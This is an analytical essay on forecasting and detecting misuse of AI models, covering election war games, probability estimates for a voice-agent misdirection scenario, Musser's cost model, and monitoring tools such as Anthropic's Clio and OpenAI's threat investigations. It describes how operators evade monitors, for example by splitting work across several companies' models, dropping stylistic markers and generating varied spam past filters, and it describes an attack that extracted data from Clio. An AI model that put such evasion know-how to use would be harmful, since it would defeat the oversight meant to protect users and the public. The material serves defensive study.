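Their examples also left out a newer way to mislead voters. Under false voting information, they list fake websites, texts, videos and messages, which somebody has to deliver, but not a chatbot giving a voter the wrong registration deadline. A county clerk may be able to respond to either by publicising the correct date, but an AI company would need to do something quite different about the chatbot.

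### Did the exercises change what officials did?

The most direct evidence comes from Clayton County, Georgia. Georgia had held regional exercises in which police and election officials practised responding to crises, including bomb threats. Clayton then received several bomb threats on Election Day but did not close any polling places. Its elections director, Shauna Dozier, told the Brennan Center that the training had been critical because her staff had to use it that day.

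The training would plausibly help police interpret threats. Government Technology reports that police who had worked with election officials could tell when a threatened address was a polling place and whether the calls formed a pattern. Other places had more trouble. The Committee for Safe and Secure Elections notes that some polling places evacuated temporarily and some needed court orders to extend their hours.

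AP also credits years of preparation, including exercises, for officials' quick responses to false claims such as the Bucks County video, but it doesn't link those responses to any particular exercise.

Much of this evidence comes from interested parties. The Brennan Center helped run the Arizona exercise and campaigns for more spending on election security. Participants who gave up two days for training may also be inclined to think it worthwhile. It is also hard to tell what the preparation prevented. In Talking Points Memo's *Election Day Went (Relatively) Smoothly Because States Prepped For Violence Like 2020*, Chris Harvey, a former Georgia elections director, asked "how much of what didn't happen was caused by all the preparedness?"

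A better study would compare how many minutes of voting trained and untrained counties lost to bomb threats. It would have to control for how well each county is run, since well-run counties are probably more likely to train. Researchers could also send the same harmless test message to trained and untrained offices and record how many in each group verified it.

Such measurements are rare in other fields too. Domestic Preparedness notes that evaluators of a full-scale drill can time how long people take to set up a command post, whereas participants in a tabletop exercise only say what they would do. There is no industry standard for judging whether the discussion was effective. Mahdi and Jafri, in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, say there is "no doubt" that exercises improve disaster planning, but they also call for more rigorous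 evaluation, which makes their certainty hard to accept fully.

### Vivid stories and built-in answers

Exercises can also mislead participants. A detailed story is easy to picture, and people may mistake that ease for likelihood. Yet each added detail makes the story less probable, as each step does in a futures wheel. A Chinese deepfake of a Senate candidate destroying ballots can't be more likely than a fake video of anybody destroying ballots, because the second includes every case of the first. A fake video of someone destroying ballots did appear in 2024, but the more specific version did not.

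At a war game held before the election, former officials, civil society leaders and technology executives dealt with imaginary emergencies that spread through deepfake videos and calls. Miles Taylor, who also warned of a deepfake "October surprise", told The Washington Times (2024) that it was "jarring" for participants to see how quickly a few threats could spiral out of control. But the organisers of a game decide how quickly its threats spread, so the participants learned very little about how likely such a crisis was, though they learned what one might feel like. Organisers could test whether a game changes participants' probability estimates by asking for them before and after it, and comparing them with the estimates of people who had read only a plain list of the same threats.

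The organisers' assumptions can also determine which remedies appear to work. In the Arizona game, a team that bought anti-phishing training never faced the phishing attack. Real training doesn't stop every employee from clicking on a bad link, so the game made training look more effective than it is. The Bipartisan Policy Center designed its exercise to build relationships between officials and outsiders, then concluded that relationships were among the best defences. That may well be true, but an exercise designed for that purpose is a weak test of it.

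The disruptors were a sensible attempt to deal with this problem. Unfortunately, Jackson and colleagues don't say which threats came from the disruptors and which from the organisers, so readers can't tell whether the disruptors thought of anything the organisers had missed. An AI company that uses such a team should first write down its own list of threats, then count how many the team adds.

Exercises on advanced AI face the same problems. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story in which companies automate AI research, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. In the story, Chinese spies steal the leading American company's model, a threat that no test of the model's refusals would reveal. But many readers took the title as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their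 median estimates were somewhat later. Both of the story's endings follow the same rapid start, so a government that tested its plans only against these two would learn little about how those plans would fare if progress were slower.

### When the forecast fails

The best argument for these exercises is that they can help even when the forecast behind them is wrong. Bill Ekblad, an election security official in Minnesota, told CyberScoop that Russian interference caught officials off guard in 2016. By 2020 they were ready for more of it, but the main problem was physical threats to election workers. He concluded that it was better to practise communicating and reacting quickly than to guess the next threat.

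The 2024 election supports his view. Arizona's teams rehearsed for deepfakes, and the state then received bomb threats. A phone list and a habit of checking with the police help in either case. Participants in the five states had even discussed bomb threats against every polling place at once, a scenario that did not require AI.

Some preparations are much less transferable. Harris and colleagues advised officials to look for badly synchronised lips and listen for robotic speech. This advice becomes outdated as the technology improves, and an official who relies on it may trust a good fake more than before. Officials can instead verify a caller by ringing back on a known number, a check that doesn't depend on how convincing the voice sounds.

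Exercises also tend to prepare people for threats that have already occurred. After election offices in Washington State received letters containing a suspicious substance in 2023, exercises across the country added a similar scenario. Votebeat's *More than 100 suspicious letters sent to election officials* (2026) describes how officials around the country received more such letters in October 2026. Offices that had rehearsed were presumably better prepared, but the exercises came too late to help the people who opened the 2023 letters.

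The plans can become outdated. The 2024 guide tells officials to report attacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises on protecting election systems, and to an information-sharing centre for election offices. By 2025, according to the Brennan Center, the federal government had cut CISA's election staff and the funding for information-sharing networks. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that cooperation between the federal government, states and industry was weakening before the midterms. None of the eight threat categories covered the loss of a partner. The next exercise could usefully include an inject in which a federal agency does not answer a call.

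## How can a lab estimate the likelihood of a misuse without precedent?

An AI company with forty possible misuses on its list can't test, rehearse and watch for all of them equally. A common way to rank them is by expected harm, the probability of each misuse multiplied by the damage it would do. The probability is hard to estimate when nobody has attempted the misuse. An analyst can get a rough figure by looking at similar past events, breaking the misuse into steps or estimating the attacker's costs. That is enough to distinguish a one-in-three risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, but not a 2 percent risk from a 4 percent risk.

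Suppose a company sells a voice agent, software that can hold a live telephone conversation rather than only play a recording, as the New Hampshire calls did. The company worries that somebody will use the agent to phone voters, pose as an election official and send them to the wrong polling place. Assume for this example that nobody has done this before.

### Borrowing a frequency

A reference class is a set of past events that resemble the new one closely enough for their frequency to serve as a first estimate. The 2024 record offers several for the voice agent:

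| Reference class | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Countries with any AI incident in a 2024 national election (IPIE) | 80% |
| National elections with AI interference since January 2023 (Alan Turing Institute) | 17% |
| Countries where a cloned voice told voters to stay at home, if New Hampshire was the only case among IPIE's 50 | 2% |
| Countries where a live voice agent misdirected voters | 0%, by assumption |

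The estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of class. The top row is much too broad because it includes parodies and honest adverts. The bottom row matches the event exactly, but a count of zero doesn't mean the event is impossible. A traditional correction, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance as (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2), where s is the number of past cases and n the number of opportunities. No cases in 50 countries gives 1 ÷ 52, or about 2 percent for the next election. If good voice agents were available in only ten of those countries, the other 40 were not real opportunities, and the estimate rises to 1 ÷ 12, or about 8 percent.

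A company that sells its agent everywhere also needs to estimate the chance of at least one case anywhere. On the same assumptions, if there were no cases in the last 50 elections, the chance of at least one in the next 50 is about 50 percent.

A reference class that shares the misuse's mechanism is often better than one that shares its subject. Fraudsters who phone people and pose as tax officials have more in common with this misuse than Prabowo's cartoon avatars do. Such fraud is common, which raises the estimate. But a fraudster makes money from a successful call, while someone who misdirects a voter usually doesn't, which lowers it. Analysts should write down several classes before calculating anything, because they can easily choose the one that gives a convenient answer.

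### Breaking the misuse into steps

The analyst can also list the steps that must happen for the misuse to do harm, and estimate how likely each one is, assuming the earlier ones have happened. All the numbers here are illustrative.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can hold the conversation despite its safeguards | 90% | 90% |
| Somebody wants to misdirect voters by phone | 40% | 36% |
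| They prefer the agent to recorded calls or human callers | 50% | 18% |
| The calls reach at least 10,000 voters | 30% | 5.4% |
| At least one in ten of those voters believes the caller | 50% | 2.7% |
| At least 100 people fail to vote as a result | 40% | 1.1% |

Two people could agree on every row and still argue about how likely the misuse is, because one means the 18 percent chance of an attempt and the other means the 1 percent chance of serious harm. The alarmed forecasts for 2024 were mostly wrong about the rows in the lower half of such a table. The breakdown also helps the company see where it can intervene. Safeguards affect the first row, for example, and a test of marginal uplift would help estimate the third.

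A reference class is a useful check on the result. The Turing Institute found AI interference of any kind in 17 percent of elections, so an 18 percent chance of this one kind looks too high, unless the technology has become much better or cheaper since. The analyst should revisit the first three rows.

The main objection to long chains is that they can make almost anything look improbable. In August 2015, the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six obstacles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. With a 50 percent chance of passing each one, Trump had an overall chance of about 2 percent, and he won the nomination. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later called this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. One surprise can't prove that 2 percent was wrong, but the method has two weaknesses.

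One is that the steps are correlated. Suppose a quarter of the people who would try this are professionals, whose chances at the last three steps are 90, 80 and 70 percent. The rest are amateurs, with chances of 10, 40 and 30 percent. The averages are 30, 50 and 40 percent, as in the table. But if the calls reach 10,000 voters, a professional probably made them, so the chances at the next two steps should go up. The correct figure for the three steps together is

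0.25 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.135

rather than 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06. The overall probability rises from 1.1 to 2.4 percent. An analyst who truly took the earlier steps as given would have written 30, 70 and 64 percent in those rows, but it is very easy to write down the averages instead.

A chain's other weakness is that it describes only one route. Someone trying to misdirect voters could also send text messages, build a fake county website, pay human callers or plant false pages for chatbots to find. If these four routes were independent and each as likely to succeed as the voice agent, the chance of at least one of the five succeeding would be about 11 percent (1 − 0.976⁵). A company that ranks each route separately might put all five near the bottom of its list, even though their shared goal belongs much higher.

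Chains can also produce estimates that are too high. An analyst who gives each of the six steps 80 percent gets 26 percent overall, and a vivid story makes it easy to assign numbers that high. The result depends heavily on how readily the analyst gives high numbers, which is another reason to check it against a reference class.

### Working out whether it pays

Whether an actor prefers AI to existing tools depends partly on money. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compared a propagandist who pays people to write social media posts with one who pays them to check posts that a language model has written. Using the model is cheaper when

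(w ÷ αL + IC) ÷ p < w ÷ L

Here w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, and α is how many times faster a person can review a post than write one. IC is the cost of generating a post, and p is the share of the model's posts that are good enough to use.

At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, a worker earns $5.47 an hour and writes 15 posts in that time, so each post costs about 36 cents. Reviewing is six times faster than writing, and generating a post costs about a cent, so each model-written draft costs about 7 cents. If three-quarters of the drafts are usable, a usable post costs about 9 cents. Because generation costs so little, using the model saves money roughly when the speedup from reviewing instead of writing (α) exceeds the average number of drafts needed for each usable post (1/p).

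The true values are uncertain, so Musser drew them at random 10,000 times. On average, using the model broke even once 25 percent of its output was usable, with a 95 percent interval of 12 to 51 percent. With 75 percent usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, with an interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Several governments had already run operations of roughly that size on Twitter. A volunteer who wanted a thousand posts would save only about $300.

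Musser also estimated how far a developer could deter propagandists by monitoring its model and banning those it caught. If propagandists had no other model and could use 75 percent of the output, the developer would need about a 4 percent chance of detecting misuse from each output to make them return to writing by hand. If they could switch to an open model that was 90 percent as good, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts. Training a new model would rarely be worth the money, because adapting an existing open one was much cheaper. American intelligence officials thought in 2024 that foreign operators were behind in developing sophisticated models of their own, but by these estimates most operators would not need their own models.

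This is good but limited evidence about incentives. The wages and output rates come from a few job adverts and press reports, almost all about Russian operations. The model also covers only the cost of content, which may be less than the cost of maintaining fake accounts and finding an audience. And propagandists don't always choose the cheapest method. Musser notes that Russian operations made little use of deepfakes for years after the technology existed, and speculates that an agency that rewards departments for their size might not want to save labour. A 70 percent saving makes a misuse more likely, but nobody can convert it directly into a probability.

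### How good is expert judgement?

Many of the numbers in such estimates come from experts, whose record on AI is mixed. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. Four of them concerned AI's performance on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On those four, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of only 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent.

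The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and individual forecasters in neither group did better than simply extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow changes, for which extending the trend works well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, so a lab should collect several independent estimates rather than rely on its most senior expert.

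Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same tendency over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes milder errors in its 2025 survey. The combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

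Many forecasters made the opposite mistake about the 2024 elections by expecting too much. The two errors are compatible because they concern different steps. Todd mainly scored what AI systems could do, whereas the election forecasters misjudged scale and effect. Todd also points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. A lab should therefore probably raise its estimates of what next year's models will be able to do by more than its estimates of how many people a misuse will reach and whether they will believe it. Some increase in the latter is still reasonable, since a more capable agent takes less skill to operate and more people may try it.

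AI systems could take over some of this work. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found them significantly worse at conditional questions, the kind in each row of a breakdown. Alexander also warns that a conditional forecast may not reveal a cause. For example, a forecaster might correctly predict more fake calls if a company releases a cheaper voice agent, but only because the release is likely to come just before a close election.

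Experts have also estimated harm directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, would happen by 2031, which implies a roughly 16 percent chance of one by then (0.62 × 0.25). These figures are of limited use for ranking misuses because they combine deliberate attacks with errors in critical infrastructure.

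The panel's forecasts of cybercrime are easier to check because they continue an existing series. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Even with a good historical record, the estimate depends on which trend the analyst extends. Losses in 2031 would be more than $80 billion if they kept doubling every three years, but about $42 billion if they kept rising by the same dollar amount each year. Both forecasts fall between these figures.

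### Britain's ratings of the cyber threat

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses standard terms for probability in its judgements. On the government's scale, "unlikely" means 25 to 35 percent, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50 percent and "almost certain" at least 95 percent. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mostly by improving existing techniques. It judged more advanced uses unlikely before 2025.

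The NCSC's assessment was much more specific about actors than most election forecasts published that year. It expected AI to give novice criminals a significant boost in phishing, from a low base, but none in moving through a network they had already entered. It expected the most capable states to gain less than novices in phishing but to be best placed to use AI in advanced attacks. But the NCSC didn't define a "moderate" or "significant" boost in measurable terms, so nobody can score these ratings exactly. Its forecast of an almost certain increase would also be hard to disprove, because it didn't state the size of the increase.

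The NCSC also said it was assuming that no breakthrough would produce AI that transforms society, and that this assumption needed regular review. In May 2025, its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* added that technical surprise was likely. It judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 because skilled people would still need to take part.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The reason the NCSC gave for its rating now looks much weaker, but this doesn't prove the NCSC wrong, because OpenAI was describing a capability and not an actual attack. Whether such an attack happens may depend more on who can get hold of a model like Astra and how well its safeguards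 work.

### Deciding what gets priority

A company can combine its estimates with the likely damage to produce a ranking. These figures, too, are illustrative:

| Misuse | Probability | Damage if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spam | 95% | $200,000 | $190,000 |
| Fake confession by a candidate | 20% | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Voters sent to the wrong polling place | 1% to 11% | $5 million | $50,000 to $550,000 |

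The risk of misdirecting voters could rank first or last, depending on whether the analyst counts one route or five and whether they allow for correlated steps. A single number would not show how much the ranking depends on these choices. The company could look for more evidence on the weakest estimate in the chain, or pay for an inexpensive safeguard that would help against several routes.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The *Preparedness Framework*, as updated in April 2025, has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion was a tracked category before the update.

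*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI would no longer assess before release whether its models could persuade or manipulate people, for instance to help swing an election. It would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and monitor use after release. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake because the models are becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than a biological weapon.

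*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, argues that only the "instantaneous or irremediable" condition could explain why OpenAI left out persuasion. It accepts the condition's purpose, since society can often deal with a gradual harm after it begins. But it objects that persuasion may be hard to reverse, because the people persuaded will not want to reverse it.

The evidence on that point is mixed. In the *Science* experiment described earlier, well over half of GPT-4o's effect had worn off after a month. But an election result generally stands until the next election, so a small, temporary shift in opinion could decide a close race if it happened when people vote. The 2024 record gave OpenAI good reason to doubt that persuasion was an imminent catastrophe, but less reason to stop measuring it, especially as the large experiments published that December showed that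 it could be measured. OpenAI could have kept the test without treating a high score as grounds for withholding a model.

Terms of service and monitoring also run into Musser's problem, since a propagandist can switch to an open model. Switching would also evade any safeguard that OpenAI might add after a test, which is a reason to publish the results so that people outside the company can prepare. The list of tracked risks may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework that August, after Astra approached its critical threshold for cybersecurity.

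European rules leave companies less freedom to drop a category of risk. Goldman and Kahn note that in April 2025, some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft code of practice for the AI Act had made testing for disinformation risks voluntary. The final code, published in July 2025, names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes using persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs of large populations. The code treats speed and irreversibility as factors that contribute to a risk, whereas OpenAI requires one or the other. OpenAI describes how it follows the code in its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*.

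Signatories must also list serious risks beyond the four named ones that their model could pose, drawing on past incidents and information about similar models. They must then decide which of these are systemic and develop scenarios for them. Stelling and colleagues found this kind of search almost entirely missing from companies' own policies. The code also requires an estimate of each risk's probability and severity, but companies can express it in words or numbers. A signatory could therefore call a misuse "unlikely" without attaching a range of percentages to the word. The NCSC's use of "unlikely" can be scored because it has such a range.

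## How can a lab detect the misuse it failed to foresee?

People will use a released model in ways the lab's list left out, however carefully the lab ranks it. The lab can find some of these uses by sorting conversations without deciding in advance what to look for, and by following up tips from outsiders. Both methods work best when many people do the same thing on the lab's own service. They are poor at finding rare misuse and almost useless for models that people run on their own computers.

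### Why ordinary detectors miss new misuse

AI companies scan conversations with classifiers, which are models trained to recognise particular kinds of harm. Classifiers learn from examples of harms already described, so they can miss a harm that takes a slightly different form. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) reports that Anthropic's classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material, even though these also broke the rules. They also wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

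Making a classifier more sensitive usually means it flags more innocent conversations too. Suppose 20 in every million conversations belong to a covert operation, and a detector catches 90 percent of those but also flags 0.1 percent of innocent conversations. For every million conversations, it will flag about 1,018, of which only 18 are real cases, so somebody has to read about 1,000 innocent conversations to find them.

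Many harmful requests also look innocent on their own. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could come from anybody. The company therefore gives more weight to patterns in a suspected group's behavior than to single prompts.

In exploratory monitoring, software groups conversations by similarity, and a person looks through the groups for anything odd. This can reveal misuse that nobody foresaw, provided the person reviewing the groups recognises it.

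### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic's Clio, which the company renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, is the best-documented tool of this kind. It works in four main steps:

1. **Summarise.** A small language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. **Group.** Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts them into clusters, often thousands of them.
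3. **Label.** A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and a short description. Clio also arranges the clusters under broader headings.
4. **Review.** Analysts browse a map of the clusters and decide which deserve a closer look.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Analysts can also use Clio to check the classifiers. A model scores how concerning each conversation seems, and the analysts look for high-scoring clusters that the classifiers rarely flagged. They found the gap in translations this way.

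To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 subjects in 15 languages. Clio matched 94 percent of them to the right subject, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. In a second set, on 18 harmful or unethical subjects such as making illegal drugs, it matched 84 percent. The error rate was more than twice as high on this second set, which matters most for detecting misuse. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's tendency to avoid such subjects, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations, and partly to overlap between the subjects.

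The researchers chose the subjects in both sets, so the results show that Clio can sort familiar material. To test discovery directly, researchers could hide an unfamiliar misuse in ordinary traffic and check whether analysts notice it.

Clio has found real misuse, though. One cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and banned them. Another cluster revealed accounts that used the same elaborate prompt to get sexual role-play. Spam and pornography are familiar forms of misuse, so in these cases Clio mainly revealed coordination that nobody had noticed.

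For the 2024 American election, Anthropic ran Clio on conversations about US politics to look for unknown risks, but most of what the company removed was campaigning it had anticipated.

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single extreme case. It can also miss small networks. Suppose a covert network accounts for 50 of a service's 10 million conversations in a week, and analysts sample a million. They can expect to draw about five of the 50. With 5,000 clusters, the average cluster holds 200 conversations, so those five would probably go unnoticed in a cluster about writing social media comments.

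### Privacy limits

In ordinary runs, Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts, and a model removes any whose description contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10 percent contained private information, compared with 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions.

Those figures don't apply to Anthropic's safety investigations, which use neither protection and can link results to individual accounts. With them, the company couldn't ban anyone and would discard the small clusters in which a covert network might appear. Anthropic limits access to a small number of authorised staff.

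Even the ordinary privacy protections may be weaker than they look. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and extracted medical details from up to 65 percent of the artificial chats they targeted. Such weaknesses matter more now that outsiders see some of the output. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations but saw only categories and percentages. An outside privacy audit found no way to identify users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that it did not cover attacks like theirs.

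Privacy protections also make mistakes harder to find. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that researchers will struggle to notice because they can't read the conversations.

### From a lead to a network

Threat investigators usually start with one suspicious thing and work outwards. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a case in which investigators followed a lead from Meta to a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, who was writing articles about African politics and sometimes pasted in Russian-language instructions from a manager.

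The investigators searched for the user's text online and found some of it on Facebook pages that posed as African news outlets. Facebook's records showed that people in Russia and Ukraine managed some of these pages. Many of the longer articles appeared on real African news sites under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. The investigators found no trace of him in the university's library, and his photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. OpenAI banned the account and Meta removed the pages.

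In another case, accounts in several countries wrote in different languages, but all of them defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Some wrote articles and others wrote the comments beneath them. One user pasted in instructions that required each fake account to post 20 times a day. None of these comments would have looked unusual alone, but the shared subject, the matching posts and the instructions connected the accounts.

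This method produces much stronger evidence than a cluster title does, but it depends on a lead, and some leads come by luck. OpenAI describes a scam network, probably in Cambodia, that sent one of its text messages to an OpenAI investigator.

### Old methods and new uses

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. It found that the networks were mostly adding AI to their existing methods. The table separates familiar methods from uses that were new or unusual, either as OpenAI described them or compared with the predictions for 2024.

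| Report | Familiar methods, done faster | New or unusual uses |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Phishing, debugging malware, translating scam messages | Proposals for government surveillance tools; prompts for other companies' video generators |
| February 2026 | Romance scams, fake law firms, planted articles | A flirtatious chatbot that passed victims on to human scammers; editing police reports on covert operations |
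| October 2026 | Fake journalists, a front organisation, forged leaks | Mainly internal reports to a superior |

In the October 2025 cases, OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave hackers new offensive abilities. This finding about marginal uplift doesn't mean that every use was foreseen. The predictions for 2024 focused on what the public would see, and hardly anyone warned that propagandists would use chatbots for office work.

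A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT and described a much larger effort, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. A monitor that looked only for propaganda would have missed all this, because the user was asking for help with office work.

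The Russian operation in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, followed a similar pattern. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America and mostly used ChatGPT to report to a superior. OpenAI placed it in Category Five of the six-point Breakout Scale, the highest rating for any operation it had disrupted. The four election networks it disrupted in 2024 were all in Category Two.

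That increase is worrying, but the scale measures an operation's reach, not how much AI helped. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the centre's published work appeared to be original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operators did use ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. In the same report, OpenAI described an Iranian operation that invented seven Western journalists and used their names on nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

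A few tactics do seem new. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes one it calls apparently novel, in which operators invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who was already criticising the United States. This tactic is hard to detect because the influencer is real and the encouragement may look like ordinary fan mail.

### AkiraBot, a late detection

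AkiraBot was a program that sent spam through the contact forms and chat windows of small businesses' websites to sell a dubious search-engine service. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, explains in *AkiraBot* that the program copied text from a website and sent it with a template to an OpenAI model, which wrote a message that mentioned what the business did. Every message was different, which probably helped the spam get past filters that look for repeated text.

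The program targeted more than 420,000 websites, and its logs from January 2025 recorded over 80,000 successes. After SentinelLABS reported the campaign, OpenAI disabled the key the spammer's program used to access its models. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* says the activity went unnoticed for four months. It may have lasted about seven, because the program's files date from September 2024 and SentinelLABS found activity continuing until its report in April 2025.

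This was a failure of detection more than of foresight. OpenAI had found medical spam on GPT-3 years earlier, so it knew spammers would want its models. But AkiraBot's requests looked like ordinary marketing. The harm came from sending the messages to people who hadn't asked for them, which happened outside OpenAI's service.

The campaign still left a detectable pattern, because every version of the program used one of the same two keys. If the program requested one message for each site over seven months, it would have made about 2,000 requests a day, all from the same template. An honest marketing firm might do the same, so the volume alone would not justify a ban, but it could have prompted someone to check where the messages were going. In its reply to SentinelLABS, OpenAI thanked the researchers but did not explain why its own monitoring had missed the campaign.

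### What incident databases add

A lab can also learn from misuse of other companies' models. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind classified the tactics and goals in about 200 cases from news reports. They found that most cases needed little technical skill and faking a real person's likeness was among the most common tactics. IPIE's 215 incidents and the seven practices of Gulbrandsen and colleagues provide similar information about elections. The AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, cover AI harms of every kind, including accidents.

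These collections include misuse of open models, which no company's logs contain. Sorting cases into categories also makes a new kind of misuse easier to spot, because it won't fit the existing ones. If ten cases in a row end up under "other", the categories probably need changing.

A database built from news reports won't include a propagandist's status reports to a superior unless an AI company publishes them. Databases and company reports therefore complement each other, though neither can show how common a misuse is.

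### Where nobody is looking

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leave the largest gap in detection. The developer receives no conversations to cluster and has no account to ban. The Chinese campaign ran such models on its own equipment, and OpenAI learned of it only because somebody also used ChatGPT for editing.

Some operators use several companies' models, so each company sees only part of the work. In a Russian operation that OpenAI calls Stop News, the operators had ChatGPT write a script, broke it into short pieces themselves and asked ChatGPT for a video prompt for each piece. They apparently gave the prompts to another company's model. ChatGPT's logs contained no video, and that company may have seen only harmless scene descriptions.

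Labs can detect more misuse when they share information. OpenAI linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed to one OpenAI had disrupted the year before, and it could make that link only because Anthropic had published the details. This works less well when an operation also uses a model from a company that publishes nothing.

Company reports are also selective. OpenAI says its section on Chinese accounts covers a selection of its disruptions and calls it a "limited snapshot". Readers can't tell whether the cases it left out were less interesting, more embarrassing or still under investigation. The figures can also be misleading. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them, but counting any scams it failed to detect would lower that ratio.

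### Using a case to change the next tests

A new case should change what the lab tests and watches for. The lab should describe the case in general terms before writing the next red-team brief, because a brief that only repeats the details will find only the same misuse again. These are examples of what it might do:

| Case | Next red-team brief | Next warning indicator |
|---|---|---|
| AkiraBot | Promote a worthless service to 10,000 businesses using only polite messages | One customer fills the same template for thousands of unrelated websites |
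| Russian research centre | Run a fake institute for a month, including its paperwork | Reports to a manager that describe invented people or planted stories |
| Romance scam | Run a dating agency that uses a chatbot for first contact | A chatbot and several staff accounts push the same people towards payments |
| Stop News | Make a propaganda video when each model sees only one step | Political scripts cut into short prompts for another company's model |

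The lab then needs to test each indicator on ordinary traffic. Many novelists write about invented people, and many film-makers split scripts into short prompts. If an indicator flags thousands of them, reviewers will soon ignore it.

Indicators also become less reliable as operators adapt to them. Once people began to treat long dashes as a sign of AI writing, a scam network told ChatGPT to leave them out. A lab that publishes its indicators should expect similar evasion, so it may be better to publish the case but keep the exact detection rule private. Indicators based on what an operation needs, such as reaching thousands of websites, should stay useful longer than those based on style.

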